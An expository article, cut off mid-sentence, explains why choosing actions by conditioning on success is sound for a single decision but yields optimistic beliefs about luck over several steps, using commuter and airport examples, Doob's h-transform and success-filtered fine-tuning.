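# Choosing actions by conditioning on success: why it is sound for one decision and turns optimistic over several

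## What does it mean to choose an action by assuming success?

Success conditioning is a method of choosing actions in which the agent (a person, robot or program) assumes a good outcome and infers which actions probably came before it. The more familiar method is to predict where each available action leads and pick the one with the best prospects.

Choosing an action by assuming success means working backwards from a good outcome to the actions likely to have led to it. For a single decision this is sensible, because it shifts probability towards actions that tend to work. Over several steps it can become wishful thinking, because the same assumption makes lucky accidents look more likely than they are. It also changes what the agent expects of its own later choices. All of these effects follow from ordinary probability theory.

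### The parts of a decision

A woman leaving her office wants to catch the last train home. She can walk to the station or take the bus. The bus is faster than walking when the road is clear and slower when there is a jam, but she cannot see the road from the office. If the bus gets stuck, she can stay on or get off and run.

Her situation at any moment is a *state*, written s, such as being at the office with half an hour left or on a stuck bus with ten minutes left. In each state she picks an *action*, a. The same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so each pair of state and action has its *transition probabilities*, the true probabilities of each next state. Anything she does not control, such as a traffic jam, is a *chance event*. One complete sequence of states and actions, from the office door to the end of the evening, is a *trajectory*. *Success* is a yes-or-no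 event, settled by the time the trajectory ends. Here it means catching the train, and missing it by ten seconds counts the same as missing it by an hour. The usual name in the literature for a problem of this form is a Markov decision process.

The *prior policy*, π₀, is the set of probabilities with which she takes each action in each state before anyone assumes anything about the outcome. Hers comes from habit, since she usually takes the bus and almost never gets off a stuck one. In machine learning, it is often the behaviour that produced the recorded data. Levine (2018), in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, stresses that the prior measures how probable an action is, not how probable it is to be the best one. For simplicity, the tutorial gives every action the same prior probability.

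Two more quantities complete the notation:

V₀(s) = P(success | s)

Q₀(s, a) = P(success | s, a)

V₀(s) is the probability of success from state s when every action from then on follows the prior policy. Q₀(s, a) is the probability of success after taking action a in that state and following the prior policy afterward. V₀(s) is therefore the average of Q₀(s, a) over the actions, weighted by each action's probability under the prior policy. Q₀ can be low even for an action that would probably succeed with better choices later. For example, if the bus gets stuck, the woman might still succeed by getting off and running, but her Q₀ for taking the bus may be low because she stays in her seat under the prior policy.

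### What conditioning changes

To condition on an event is to recompute every probability on the assumption that the event occurs. Bayes' rule says how. For any uncertain thing x in the model,

P(x | success) = P(x) × P(success | x) / P(success)

The rule multiplies the prior probability of x by the probability of success given x, then divides by the overall probability of success. So x becomes more probable if it helps success, less probable if it hurts success, and stays the same if it has no effect. An action with zero probability under the prior policy still has zero probability after conditioning, so it can never be chosen this way.

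When x is the action in the present state, the result is the *conditioned policy*:

π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, success)

The probabilities on the right come from the prior policy. The rule multiplies each action's prior probability by its chance of success, then rescales the results to sum to one.

But the rule does not restrict x to actions. If the woman assumes that she catches the train, it also becomes more probable that the road is clear and that she will run if the bus gets stuck. A colleague who learns the next morning that she caught it would be right to draw both conclusions, but the woman has only supposed that she catches it.

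This even-handedness was part of the appeal for the people who developed the idea under the name *planning as inference*. In the 2009 paper *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint described goals as "mental observations" of future events. For example, someone sees an advertisement for ice cream and pictures eating one. The model fixes a future variable to that value, as though she had already seen it happen, and then infers everything in between, including her next step. Toussaint points out that the calculation hardly needs to distinguish actions from perceptions. That is elegant in a general theory of the mind, but it calls for care when someone is deciding whether to take a bus, because she has no control over the traffic.

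### An action, a plan or a forecast

A conditioned model contains a probability for every possible trajectory, given success, and people take different things out of it.

The most modest use of conditioning on success is to choose only an action for the present state. The woman looks up π₊ at the office, boards the bus or starts walking, sees where she has ended up, and conditions again from there. If the bus is stuck, the new calculation starts from that fact, and assuming success cannot change it.

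A plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. In 2003, Attias chose a plan by computing the most probable sequence of actions given that a goal is reached at a set time. Raiko and Tornio later developed the same idea independently and called it "optimistic inference control". Toussaint notes that such a sequence does not necessarily maximize expected return, the average total reward along a trajectory.

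A fixed sequence of actions leaves no room to react. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route in which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" are both gambles. "Enter, then take whichever is open" works, but it isn't a fixed sequence, so a planner that scores only fixed sequences may choose a long, safe detour. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments with planners from active inference, a related theory with roots in neuroscience. It compared them in a maze with random outcomes, where a cue gives useful information. The planner that scored fixed plans checked the cue in only 66% of episodes and otherwise took the safe option. Planners that allowed for later reactions performed almost perfectly.

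One compromise is to plan an entire trajectory to the goal, carry out only the first few steps, and then plan again, as the planner in *Planning as Descent* (2025) does.

The last thing to take from the conditioned model is a forecast of what will happen. The model is least trustworthy here because it gives success a probability of one by construction. It predicts an evening with the road mostly clear and the woman on the train. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) warns against confusing the states that occur along successful trajectories with the states an agent will reach by copying the actions in them. The two sets of states can differ because successful trajectories result partly from good actions and partly from luck, and the agent can copy only the actions. They coincide when transitions are deterministic, meaning that each action has exactly one possible result.

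The literature does not always distinguish these uses. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found that "planning as inference" covers several different calculations. Some papers sum over all trajectories. Others look for the single most probable trajectory, states and actions together. For the woman, that "plan" would include a clear road. Still others look for the action sequence that does best on average over the states it might lead to. None of these is exactly planning when outcomes are uncertain, and by their analysis all are adequate only where chance plays a small part.

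### Conditioning is not maximizing

An agent that maximizes always takes the action with the highest chance of success, while an agent that conditions on success takes that action more often than its prior policy did, which can improve the success rate much less. Russo gives an example with two options and no later steps. The first option succeeds with probability 0.495 and the second with probability 0.505, and the prior policy picks each half the time. Maximizing means always taking the second, for a success rate of 0.505. Conditioning means taking the second with probability 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, one hundredth of the available gain.

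The agent can close the gap by repeatedly adopting the conditioned policy as its new prior policy and conditioning again. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that for a broad class of problems this process converges to the best performance possible with the actions that the original prior policy allowed. Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds on the better option by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so that option needs about 230 rounds to reach a 99% share of the choices.

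Problems with several steps give another reason to repeat the inference. Toussaint explains that one pass is not enough to find an optimal policy, because the best action now depends on what the agent will do later, and the later actions in the model have to improve too. In *Planning as inference* (2012), Botvinick and Toussaint describe a cycle of assuming reward, inferring the actions that make that assumption most plausible, updating the policy, and starting over.

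Conditioning is a weaker operation than maximizing, but some people prefer it, largely because it is easy. It only requires collecting trajectories, keeping the ones that succeeded, and imitating them, while maximizing requires some estimate of how good each action is.

### Where people use it

The idea goes back at least to the 1980s, when researchers working on influence diagrams, a graphical notation for decision problems, replaced the usual numerical measure of value with a random "success event" whose probability was proportional to that value. This let them use standard inference methods to choose actions. Botvinick and Toussaint later suggested that brains might plan in a similar way, though they acknowledged that most of the work so far was theoretical.

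A well-known version in machine learning is the return-conditioned sequence model, a network that learns to predict the next item in a series and is conditioned on a return instead of yes-or-no success. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, rewrote recorded trajectories so that each step consists of the return (the reward still to come in that trajectory), then the state, then the action. The network learns to predict the action from what precedes it. To use the trained network, a user enters a desired return and the starting state. The network outputs an action, the agent carries it out, the program subtracts the reward received from the target, and the cycle repeats. The Decision Transformer therefore supplies actions one at a time rather than a plan. In a small demonstration, a network trained only on random walks around a graph produced shortest paths when given high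 target returns. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the usual practice is to set the initial target above the highest return that is theoretically possible.

The most widespread use today is probably in training language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Russo's description, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and success is a correct answer or a good rating. Developers sample many answers from a model, discard the failures, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on the rest. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The filtering applies Bayes' rule, since the answers that remain follow the model's own distribution conditioned on success. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call it a standard method for training language-model agents. In their software-repair tasks,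 success means that the submitted fix passes the tests. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, reports sampling four candidate chains of reasoning per question, filtering them for correct answers and other criteria, and keeping about a million examples for training.

### Sound rules and optimistic beliefs

A conditioning rule is *sound* if it favours actions in proportion to their true chance of success and never lowers the overall chance of success. A belief or forecast is *optimistic* if it is more favourable than what happens when the agent acts on it.

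A sound rule for choosing actions can still produce an optimistic forecast. Suppose the bus is the woman's better choice, even allowing for jams. If she assumes success, she will correctly favour the bus, but she will also wrongly conclude that the road is probably clear and that she will certainly catch the train. This error does no harm if she only uses the calculation to decide to board the bus. It becomes harmful when she also relies on the forecast and turns down a colleague's offer of a spare bed for the night.

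## Why is conditioning on success sound for a single decision?

With a single decision, nothing the agent does afterwards can affect the outcome. Suppose the woman either walks or boards the bus, and if she boards, she stays on whatever happens. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, separate two questions: which action leads to success if later choices follow the prior policy, and which does so if they follow the conditioned policy. These questions have the same answer when there are no later choices. Luck still affects the outcome, but it doesn't distort the choice.

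### The derivation

Write q(a) for the chance of success after action a. This is Q₀(s, a) with the state dropped, since there is only one. In this notation, the conditioned policy is

π₊(a) = π₀(a) q(a) / Σ π₀(b) q(b), with the sum running over every action b.

The rule is sound because of what goes into q(a). If x stands for the chance events, here a clear road or a jam, then

q(a) = Σ P(x) P(success | a, x), with the sum running over every x.

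Each x enters with its true probability, bad luck included, and the averaging is finished before anyone compares one action with another.

Suppose the road is clear on half of all evenings. The bus catches the train 90% of the time on a clear road and 10% of the time in a jam, so its q is 0.5. Walking works 60% of the time regardless. Out of habit she takes the bus on 80% of evenings. Over 1,000 evenings, that gives:

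| Action | Road | Evenings | Trains caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Clear | 400 | 360 |
| Bus | Jam | 400 | 40 |
| Walk | Either | 200 | 120 |

Conditioning on success keeps only the 520 successful evenings. She took the bus on 400 of them and walked on 120, so the bus's share falls from 80% to about 77% and walking's rises from 20% to about 23%. The shift is in the right direction because walking is the better choice.

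Conditioning on success keeps the evidence about jams even though it discards the failures. The 360 bus rides that failed in a jam are missing, which lowers the bus's share of the successes. Half of the bus evenings and 60% of the walking evenings remain, so the fraction left for each action equals its q.

The road was clear on 420 of the 520 successful evenings, or 81%. If she treated 81% as the chance of a clear road and compared her options again, the bus would seem to work 75% of the time and she would take it. She would then be using the assumption of success twice, once to raise her estimate of a clear road and once to choose, whereas the conditioned policy uses it only once.

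### How much the success rate rises

To find the new success rate, average q over the conditioned policy. Write E for an average over actions drawn from the prior policy. The old rate is E[q], and the new one is

Σ π₊(a) q(a) = E[q²] / E[q].

Subtracting the old rate leaves the gain:

E[q²] / E[q] − E[q] = Var(q) / E[q].

Var(q) is the variance of q, the average squared distance of the actions' success chances from their mean. A variance is never negative, so conditioning can't lower the success rate. It leaves the rate unchanged only when every action the prior policy takes has the same q. For the woman, the variance is 0.0016 and the gain is 0.0016/0.52, or about 0.003, which raises her success rate from 52% to 52.3%.

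This variance measures how much the average outcome differs between actions, not how much luck changes the outcome of any one action. The bus is much more of a gamble than walking, but that doesn't add to the gain, which depends only on the difference between their averages.

Dividing the gain by E[q] once more gives the relative improvement, Var(q)/E[q]², which Russo calls action-influence. He shows that it exactly equals a standard measure of how far the policy has moved, the chi-squared divergence:

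Σ (π₊(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a).

So for a single decision, anyone who knows both policies can calculate the relative improvement without trying the new one. Russo also proves a guarantee of improvement for multi-step problems.

His example with success chances of 0.495 and 0.505 is a *two-armed bandit*, the usual name for a one-off choice between two gambles, after the slot machine. Conditioning on success gains little here because each arm's success chance is only 0.005 from the mean of 0.5. The variance is therefore 0.000025, and by the gain formula the gain is 0.00005.

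For two actions with equal prior probability, a little algebra gives the share of the available gain that one round captures:

(q₂ − q₁) / (q₂ + q₁), where q₂ is the larger.

In Russo's bandit, one round captures 1% of the possible gain. If the two actions instead have success chances of 0.01 and 0.02, the difference between them is the same, but one round captures a third of the gain. If the chances are 0.98 and 0.99, one round captures about half of one percent, even though the second action fails half as often as the first. Conditioning on success is therefore better at finding an action that sometimes works when most fail than at improving on one that nearly always works.

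Because the rule doesn't maximize, the most probable action under π₊ may not be the best one. The woman's conditioned policy still puts 77% on the bus, though the bus isn't her best action. The best action is the one with the highest ratio of conditioned to prior probability, π₊(a)/π₀(a). This ratio equals q(a)/E[q], so it ranks the actions correctly whatever her habits are.

### Repeating the step

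Suppose the agent adopts π₊ as its new prior policy and conditions again. With a single decision, q(a) doesn't depend on the policy, so each round multiplies every action's weight by the same q(a) as before. After k rounds,

πₖ(a) is proportional to π₀(a) q(a)ᵏ.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, prove this by induction. The same weights also come from assuming, just once, that the agent tried the same action on k separate occasions and succeeded every time. A long unbroken run of successes is strong evidence that the agent chose the better of two actions with similar success rates, even though a single success is weak evidence.

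This is why Russo's bandit needs about 230 rounds to put 99% probability on the better arm, since (0.505/0.495)ᵏ reaches 99 at about k = 230. By then the success rate is about 0.5049. A bad starting point increases the number of rounds only moderately. If the prior policy had picked the better arm only once in a thousand tries, reaching 99% would take about 575 rounds.

Brun and Sun give the success rate after k rounds as E[qᵏ⁺¹]/E[qᵏ], again averaging over the original prior policy. They also bound the number of rounds needed to come within a small distance ε of the best available rate. The bound grows only with log(1/ε), but this is multiplied by one over the logarithm of the ratio between the best and second-best success chances. That multiplier becomes very large when the two chances are close. They point out that anyone who knows the values of q can pick the largest and finish in one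 step. They think the slowness helps when an agent has to estimate q from experience, because every action that started with some probability keeps some, so the agent goes on collecting evidence about all of them.

### The equivalence in early decision analysis

Zhang (2013) credits Gregory Cooper with starting the work of turning influence diagrams into inference problems (*Probabilistic Inference in Influence Diagrams*). *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) converts each diagram into a belief network, in which every node is a chance event. Each decision becomes a chance node with an arbitrary prior, and the value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, becomes the probability of success.

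His worked example has two actions and a hidden condition that, given the available evidence, holds with probability 0.62. The first action is worth 4 if the condition holds and −1 if it doesn't. The second is worth −3 if it holds and 7 if it doesn't. Adding 3 to each value and dividing by 10 turns them into success chances of 0.7 and 0.2 for the first action, and 0 and 1 for the second. Averaged over the hidden condition, the first action succeeds with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.38. Undoing the rescaling gives expected values of about 2.1 and 0.8.

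The second action has the best outcome in the problem, guaranteed success if the condition is false, but it ranks lower because its bad case is more likely. The same averaging over luck protects the woman from the bus. The rescaling is safe because it is linear, so it changes the units of the averages but not their order.

Cooper set the decision to each option in turn, computed the probability of success, and chose the option with the highest probability. He didn't infer the decision from a distribution conditioned on success, so the prior over decisions made no difference, and he noted that its exact values were not critical.

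In *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, Shachter and Peot (1992) gave every option the same prior probability, treated success as if it had been observed, and chose the option that was then most probable. They proved that this maximizes expected utility, though they admitted that it might seem surprising to pick the most probable action given the best possible outcome. With equal priors, π₊(a) is proportional to q(a), so the most probable action is also the one most likely to succeed. The method depends on the equal priors, and with the woman's habits as priors it would pick the bus.

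Both of these methods end by maximizing. Dayan and Hinton (1997) gave an early analysis of a more gradual method in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*. They studied the relative payoff procedure, a learning rule Hinton had proposed in 1989, and showed circumstances in which it is guaranteed to raise the average return even when it makes large changes to the policy. Their proof linked the rule to expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) notes that Dayan and Hinton considered only the bandit case, with one state and a finite number of actions.

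### What the guarantee requires

The event the agent conditions on has to be the outcome it wants. If the woman conditions on reaching the platform ten minutes early, she will favour actions that tend to get her there early, which may not be the ones that most often let her catch the train.

The action also needs a positive probability under the prior policy, since conditioning can't introduce an action that the policy never takes. If she takes an action very rarely, the formula still gives it its proper weight, but in practice a few hundred recorded evenings may not contain a single example of it.

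The last requirement is that no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. The derivation treats P(success | a) as the chance that the agent will succeed if it takes action a. In records, the same expression is how often the people who chose a succeeded. The two can differ greatly if those people knew something that the agent doesn't.

Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a stock trader. An expert can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, and always makes a profit by buying before a rise and selling before a fall. A model learns from records of the trades, which leave out what the expert knew. Since every purchase and every sale in the records makes a profit, the model buys half the time, sells half the time, and predicts a profit with certainty in both cases. It actually makes a profit half the time. Its purchases, unlike the expert's, are not evidence that the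 price will rise, because nothing about the coming price influenced them.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse the same structure using two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. Call the hidden cause θ, which is the direction of the price or the position of the prize. The records give

P(success | a) = Σ P(θ | a) P(success | a, θ),

while an agent that acts without knowing θ faces

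P(success | do(a)) = Σ P(θ) P(success | a, θ).

The notation do(a) means that someone sets the action from outside, so the action is no longer evidence about what led to it. The two formulas differ only in the weights on θ. The expert knows where the prize is, so if the expert opens the left box, the prize is certain to be there, and the first formula gives 1. If the copy opens the left box, the chance that the prize is there stays at one half, which is what the second formula gives. The two sets of weights are the same for an ordinary chance event such as the woman's traffic, because she can't see the road and so her choice isn't evidence about it.

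In the trader example, only the forecast goes wrong. Every recorded trade succeeded, so conditioning on success changes nothing and the copy still chooses at random. But a hidden cause can also make the choice worse. Suppose the woman learns from a colleague whose window overlooks the road. He takes the bus when the road is clear and walks when there is a jam. He catches the train on 90% of his bus evenings and 60% of his walking evenings, or 75% overall. Conditioning his record on success raises the bus's share from 50% to 60%, and the gain formula predicts a success rate of 78%. For the woman, though, the bus gets her home only 50% of the time, and walking 60%. Copying his original mix would get her home on 55% of evenings, but the conditioned version gets her home on 54%. With the right q, conditioning could never lower her success rate.

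Ortega and colleagues conclude from this kind of case that planning by conditioning on a goal doesn't work in general, because choosing a goal is itself an action and conditioning on it produces false beliefs about θ. That claim is too strong for a single decision. The woman who conditions her own record on success also comes to believe, falsely, that the road is 81% likely to be clear, but her policy still improves. The false belief makes her choice worse only if the recorded actions depended on θ.

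They also ran a small simulation of how the confusion can build up when an agent imitates an expert over several rounds. The expert favours the best of five slot machines, choosing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator doesn't know which machine is best. If it treats its own past choices as though the expert had made them, it takes each choice as evidence that the chosen machine is best, and becomes more likely to choose it again. In three runs of 20 rounds, this imitator settled on the best machine in one run and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. An imitator that learned only from its winnings ended up favouring the best machine in all three of its runs. Six short runs can't establish how often this happens, but they do illustrate the mechanism.

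Early work on influence diagrams set up its models so that the problem couldn't arise. Cooper deleted every arrow leading into a decision node before he gave it a prior, so a decision couldn't be a symptom of anything. Shachter and Peot let a decision depend only on information that the decision maker would have. The problem appears when the prior policy comes from other people's behaviour, as it does in much of machine learning, unless the agent can see everything relevant that those people saw. Ortega and colleagues add that the problem may be negligible when the agent's observations reveal most of that information.

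Another remedy is for the agent to act and learn from its own results. From a few months of her own evenings, the woman would learn that the bus works half the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The copy chooses without access to the hidden information, so records of its own behaviour contain no link between action and hidden cause. A model trained on those records learns the correct probabilities.

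One experiment used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were always the same, and five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew all 15, but the model could learn only the ten fixed ones. After training on the experts' games, the model was far too confident that its own guesses had opened the lock. Further training on its own games cut a measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy at the task rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the extra training couldn't teach it the five settings that only the experts knew.

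## What does assuming success do to beliefs about chance events?

For a single decision, we average over the traffic using its true probabilities before comparing the bus with walking. Conditioning on success still revises the probability of the traffic, and over a whole trajectory it revises the probability of every chance event. A simple formula gives these revised probabilities and shows how much assuming success favors lucky outcomes.

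### Separating actions from luck

Under the prior policy, the probability of a trajectory from a given starting state s₀ is a product:

P(trajectory) = Π π₀(a|s) P(s'|s, a), with the product running over every step.

Here s' is the state that follows s. Conditioning on success drops the trajectories that fail and divides the probability of each remaining one by V₀(s₀), the overall chance of success, so that they add up to one. To see how this division is shared out among the steps, give V₀ the value 1 in a final state that counts as success and 0 in one that counts as failure. Applying Bayes' rule one step at a time then gives

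P(a | s, success) = π₀(a|s) Q₀(s, a) / V₀(s)

P(s' | s, a, success) = P(s'|s, a) V₀(s') / Q₀(s, a)

The upper line is the conditioned policy, and the lower line is a new set of transition probabilities. The new probabilities still sum to one because Q₀(s, a) is the average of V₀(s') over the possible next states. They give more weight to next states that are better than average for that action and less to those that are worse.

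When the steps are multiplied together, almost everything cancels. For a trajectory with two actions, the correction factors are

Q₀(s₀,a₀)/V₀(s₀) × V₀(s₁)/Q₀(s₀,a₀) × Q₀(s₁,a₁)/V₀(s₁) × V₀(s₂)/Q₀(s₁,a₁) = V₀(s₂)/V₀(s₀)

The product telescopes to 1/V₀(s₀) if s₂ is a success and to 0 if it is a failure. So the step-by-step corrections together have the same effect as conditioning the whole trajectory on success.

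If the starting state is also random, assuming success multiplies its probability by V₀(s₀)/P(success). Someone who assumes success before looking at the clock will also come to believe that it is early. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) treats the policy, the transition probabilities and the starting state as things to infer from the assumption of success.

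*Multiscale Markov Decision Problems* (2012) derives the correction for an action and the next state together. Q₀ cancels out, leaving V₀(s')/V₀(s), so the combined correction depends only on how much the agent's prospects improved, whether through a good choice or luck.

### Doob's h-transform

Without the actions, the formula for the altered transitions is *Doob's h-transform*, a classic result in probability theory that *Doob's Lagrangian* (2024) traces to a 1957 work by the mathematician Joseph Doob. According to *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014), Doob's original problem was to condition a random process on leaving a region through a chosen part of its boundary. For each state, h is the probability of leaving through that part, so it corresponds to V₀. The transform multiplies each transition probability by h(next state)/h(present state).

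*Doob's h-transform* (Bloemendal, 2010) describes the formula as just Bayes' rule and applies it to a gambler who bets one pound at a time on a fair coin until he reaches a target or goes broke. With i pounds, his chance of reaching a target of M pounds is i/M. If he assumes that he will reach it, the probability he assigns to winning the next toss rises from 1/2 to (i + 1)/(2i). That is 100% when he has one pound left, 75% when he has two, and 55% when he has ten. Because M does not appear in this expression, his beliefs about the coin are the same whether his target is twenty pounds or a million.

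Bloemendal also gives the formula for an unfair coin. Suppose the gambler wins only 40% of tosses and wants to turn ten pounds into twenty. His true chance of success is about 1.7%. If he assumes that he succeeds, the formula gives him about a 60% chance of winning the next toss. This figure gets closer to 60% as he gets richer, so the assumption nearly swaps his chances of winning and losing a toss once he has enough money.

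Physicists use these altered probabilities to simulate rare events. This produces the same collection of trajectories as running ordinary simulations and keeping only the few in which the event happens, but without discarding any. Coghi and Garrahan (2025), in *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning*, call the discarding method highly inefficient and often impossible in practice. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) derives an h-transform from control theory, as the best strategy for a controller that can adjust the transition probabilities. Someone running a simulation can adjust them because the program draws the random numbers, but the gambler can't change the probabilities of his coin.

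### The highway and the train

A man has to reach the airport before check-in closes. He can drive on the highway or take a train to the airport station and then a shuttle bus. The highway is clear 20% of the time, and then he is sure to make it. The other 80% of the time it is jammed, and his chance is 5%. The train is punctual 90% of the time, which gives him a 60% chance because the shuttle is unreliable. If the train is late, he has no chance. So

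Q₀(highway) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

Q₀(train) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54

If his prior policy picks each option half the time, his success rate is 0.39. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities to 31% for the highway (0.24/0.78) and 69% for the train. This raises his success rate to 0.448, and the choice is sound, as it must be for a single decision.

His beliefs about chance events change much more. Given that he takes the highway and succeeds, the probability of a clear road is 0.2 × 1/0.24, or 83%, up from 20%. Given that he takes the train and succeeds, the train was certainly punctual. On the last leg, a man in a jam has a 5% chance of succeeding, but the conditioned model assigns it 100%.

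There are three ways to succeed. This table gives the correction factors for each:

| Route to success | Choice of transport | Road or train | Last leg | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear highway | 0.62 | 4.17 | 1 | 2.56 |
| Jammed highway | 0.62 | 0.21 | 20 | 2.56 |
| Punctual train | 1.38 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.56 |

The factors in each row multiply to 1/0.39 because the product telescopes. On the jammed highway, the model gives the jam a lower probability than it really has, then offsets this by multiplying the chance of getting through by twenty.

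### Using the altered beliefs to compare actions

The woman would have taken the bus if she had used the assumption of success twice. Suppose the man does the same: he treats the 83% as the chance of a clear road on his next journey and compares his options again, using the true chances for the last leg:

Highway: 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.84

Train: 1 × 0.6 = 0.60

The highway now looks much better than the train, but if he acts on these scores and drives, he'll make his flight 24% of the time, compared with 54% by train.

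The size of the distortion follows a familiar pattern. Averaging V₀(s') with the altered transition probabilities gives each action a score of

Q₀(s, a) + Var(V₀(s')) / Q₀(s, a)

where the variance is over the next states that can follow that action. The added term has the same form as the gain from a single decision, Var(q)/E[q]. There the variance came from differences between actions, and the agent could collect the gain by choosing the better ones more often. Here it comes from differences between the possible outcomes of one action, and the man can't choose among those. The term adds 0.60 to the highway's score and 0.06 to the train's. Because it divides the variance by Q₀, it is most generous to gambles that usually fail.

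The problem remains if the man conditions a second time instead of maximizing. If he puts the inflated scores into the rule in place of the true Q₀, the highway's share rises to 58% and his success rate falls to 0.365, below the 0.39 he started with. The guarantee that conditioning never lowers the success rate depends on using the true transition probabilities.

If he also uses the altered probabilities for the last leg, both options score 1, because every trajectory in the conditioned model succeeds. The model's forecasts then can't help him choose between actions.

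The mistake is easy to make with recorded data. The successful journeys are enough to calculate the conditioned policy correctly, but anyone who also uses them to estimate the traffic, and then plans with that estimate, will get 83%.

### How much of the change is luck?

The correction factors also make it possible to measure how much of the assumed success comes from actions and how much from chance. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For every successful trajectory from s₀,

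−log P(success) = Σ log [Q₀(s,a)/V₀(s)] + Σ log [V₀(s')/Q₀(s,a)]

The terms to the left of the plus sign come from actions, and those to the right come from chance events. Natural logarithms give values in nats, so −log 0.39 in the example is 0.942 nats.

The total is the same for every successful trajectory, but the split between action and chance varies, and either part can be negative. For driving on a clear highway, the action contributes −0.486 nats, because driving was the worse choice, and chance contributes 1.427. For taking a train that runs on time, the action contributes 0.325 nats and chance contributes 0.616.

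Averaging over the successful trajectories gives a split for the problem as a whole. Each part then becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and these are never negative. The action part measures how far the conditioned policy has moved from the prior policy:

0.308 × log(0.308/0.5) + 0.692 × log(0.692/0.5) = 0.076 nats

The chance part measures how far the altered transition probabilities have moved from the true ones. Over all successful highway journeys its average is −log 0.24, or 1.427 nats, and for the train it is −log 0.54, or 0.616 nats:

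0.308 × 1.427 + 0.692 × 0.616 = 0.866 nats

So about 8% of the change is in what the man does, and 92% is in what happens to him. Of the 0.866 nats, 0.358 come from the state of the road or the train and 0.507 from the last leg.

Coghi and Garrahan interpret the logarithm of the success probability as the "free energy" required to turn the original collection of trajectories into the conditioned one. They also describe Doob's transform as the smallest change to the process that guarantees the desired outcome. That helps explain why the chance part is so large here. Even if the man always took the train, he would miss his flight 46% of the time, so no change to his choices can guarantee success. The rest of the change has to come from the traffic, the train and the shuttle.

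Levine uses exponentiated numerical rewards instead of this example's yes-or-no event, and describes the same problem. In effect, the agent assumes that it can control chance events as well as its own actions, but is penalized for moving them away from their true probabilities. An agent with even a little of that control would use it to remove unlikely disasters from risky actions, so those actions look better than they are. *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) treats the fully conditioned distribution as a benchmark, separate from the actual problem of choosing a policy, where the transition probabilities stay fixed.

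Nats are hard to relate to missed flights. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, offer a split that adds up in the units of the outcome itself. They start from two people who buy lottery tickets, only one of whom wins. Both made equally good choices, so the difference between them is luck. To generalize this, they treat chance as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature, and show that the return of any trajectory is the average return plus the effects of the agent's actions (skill) plus the effects of nature's moves (luck). Counting success as a return of 1, this becomes

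1 = V₀(s₀) + Σ [Q₀(s,a) − V₀(s)] + Σ [V₀(s') − Q₀(s,a)]

for every successful trajectory. It telescopes like the product, with differences in place of ratios. A man who drives and finds the road clear starts at 0.39, loses 0.15 for his choice and gains 0.76 from luck.

Averaged over all the successful trajectories in the example, the equation is 1 = 0.39 + 0.058 + 0.552. The skill term, 0.058, is the gain from conditioning, which raises the policy's success rate from 0.39 to 0.448. The luck term, 0.552, is the gap between 0.448 and the success rate of 1 that the conditioned model predicts. The man can expect only the gain from skill to carry over to his next trip.

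### Two sets of visited states

With more than one decision, the average skill on successful trajectories may not equal the gain. Successful trajectories tend to pass through states that the conditioned policy reaches less often, so the average gives too much weight to skill in those states. This is why Russo's distinction between the states on successful trajectories and the states the conditioned policy visits matters in practice.

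Russo proves that conditioning on success multiplies how often the prior policy visits each state s by V₀(s)/P(success). A clear highway occurs on 10% of the prior policy's journeys and has a V₀ of 1, so it occurs on 10%/0.39, or 26%, of the successful ones. How often the conditioned policy visits a state depends instead on its own action probabilities and the true transition probabilities. It takes the highway 31% of the time and finds it clear on a fifth of those occasions, so a clear highway occurs on about 6% of its journeys.

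| State | Prior policy | Successful trajectories | Conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear highway | 10% | 26% | 6% |
| Jammed highway | 40% | 5% | 25% |
| Punctual train | 45% | 69% | 62% |
| Late train | 5% | 0% | 7% |

The clear highway is more common on successful journeys than under the prior policy, but it is least common under the conditioned policy, which, in Russo's words, "cannot re-create the luck". The man is right to learn from the successes that he should take the train more often, but doing so gives him fewer chances to be lucky on the road.

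The mismatch matters when a program has to learn the conditioned policy from examples. Suppose the man could also decide what to do in a jam, such as leaving at the next exit. With figures like these, jams would occur in only 5% of the successful journeys he could learn from but 25% of the journeys he would actually make, so he would have few examples of how to handle them.

Russo bounds the damage. If a learned policy imitates the successful trajectories imperfectly, with an excess prediction error of Δ nats per trajectory, its success rate differs from the conditioned policy's by at most

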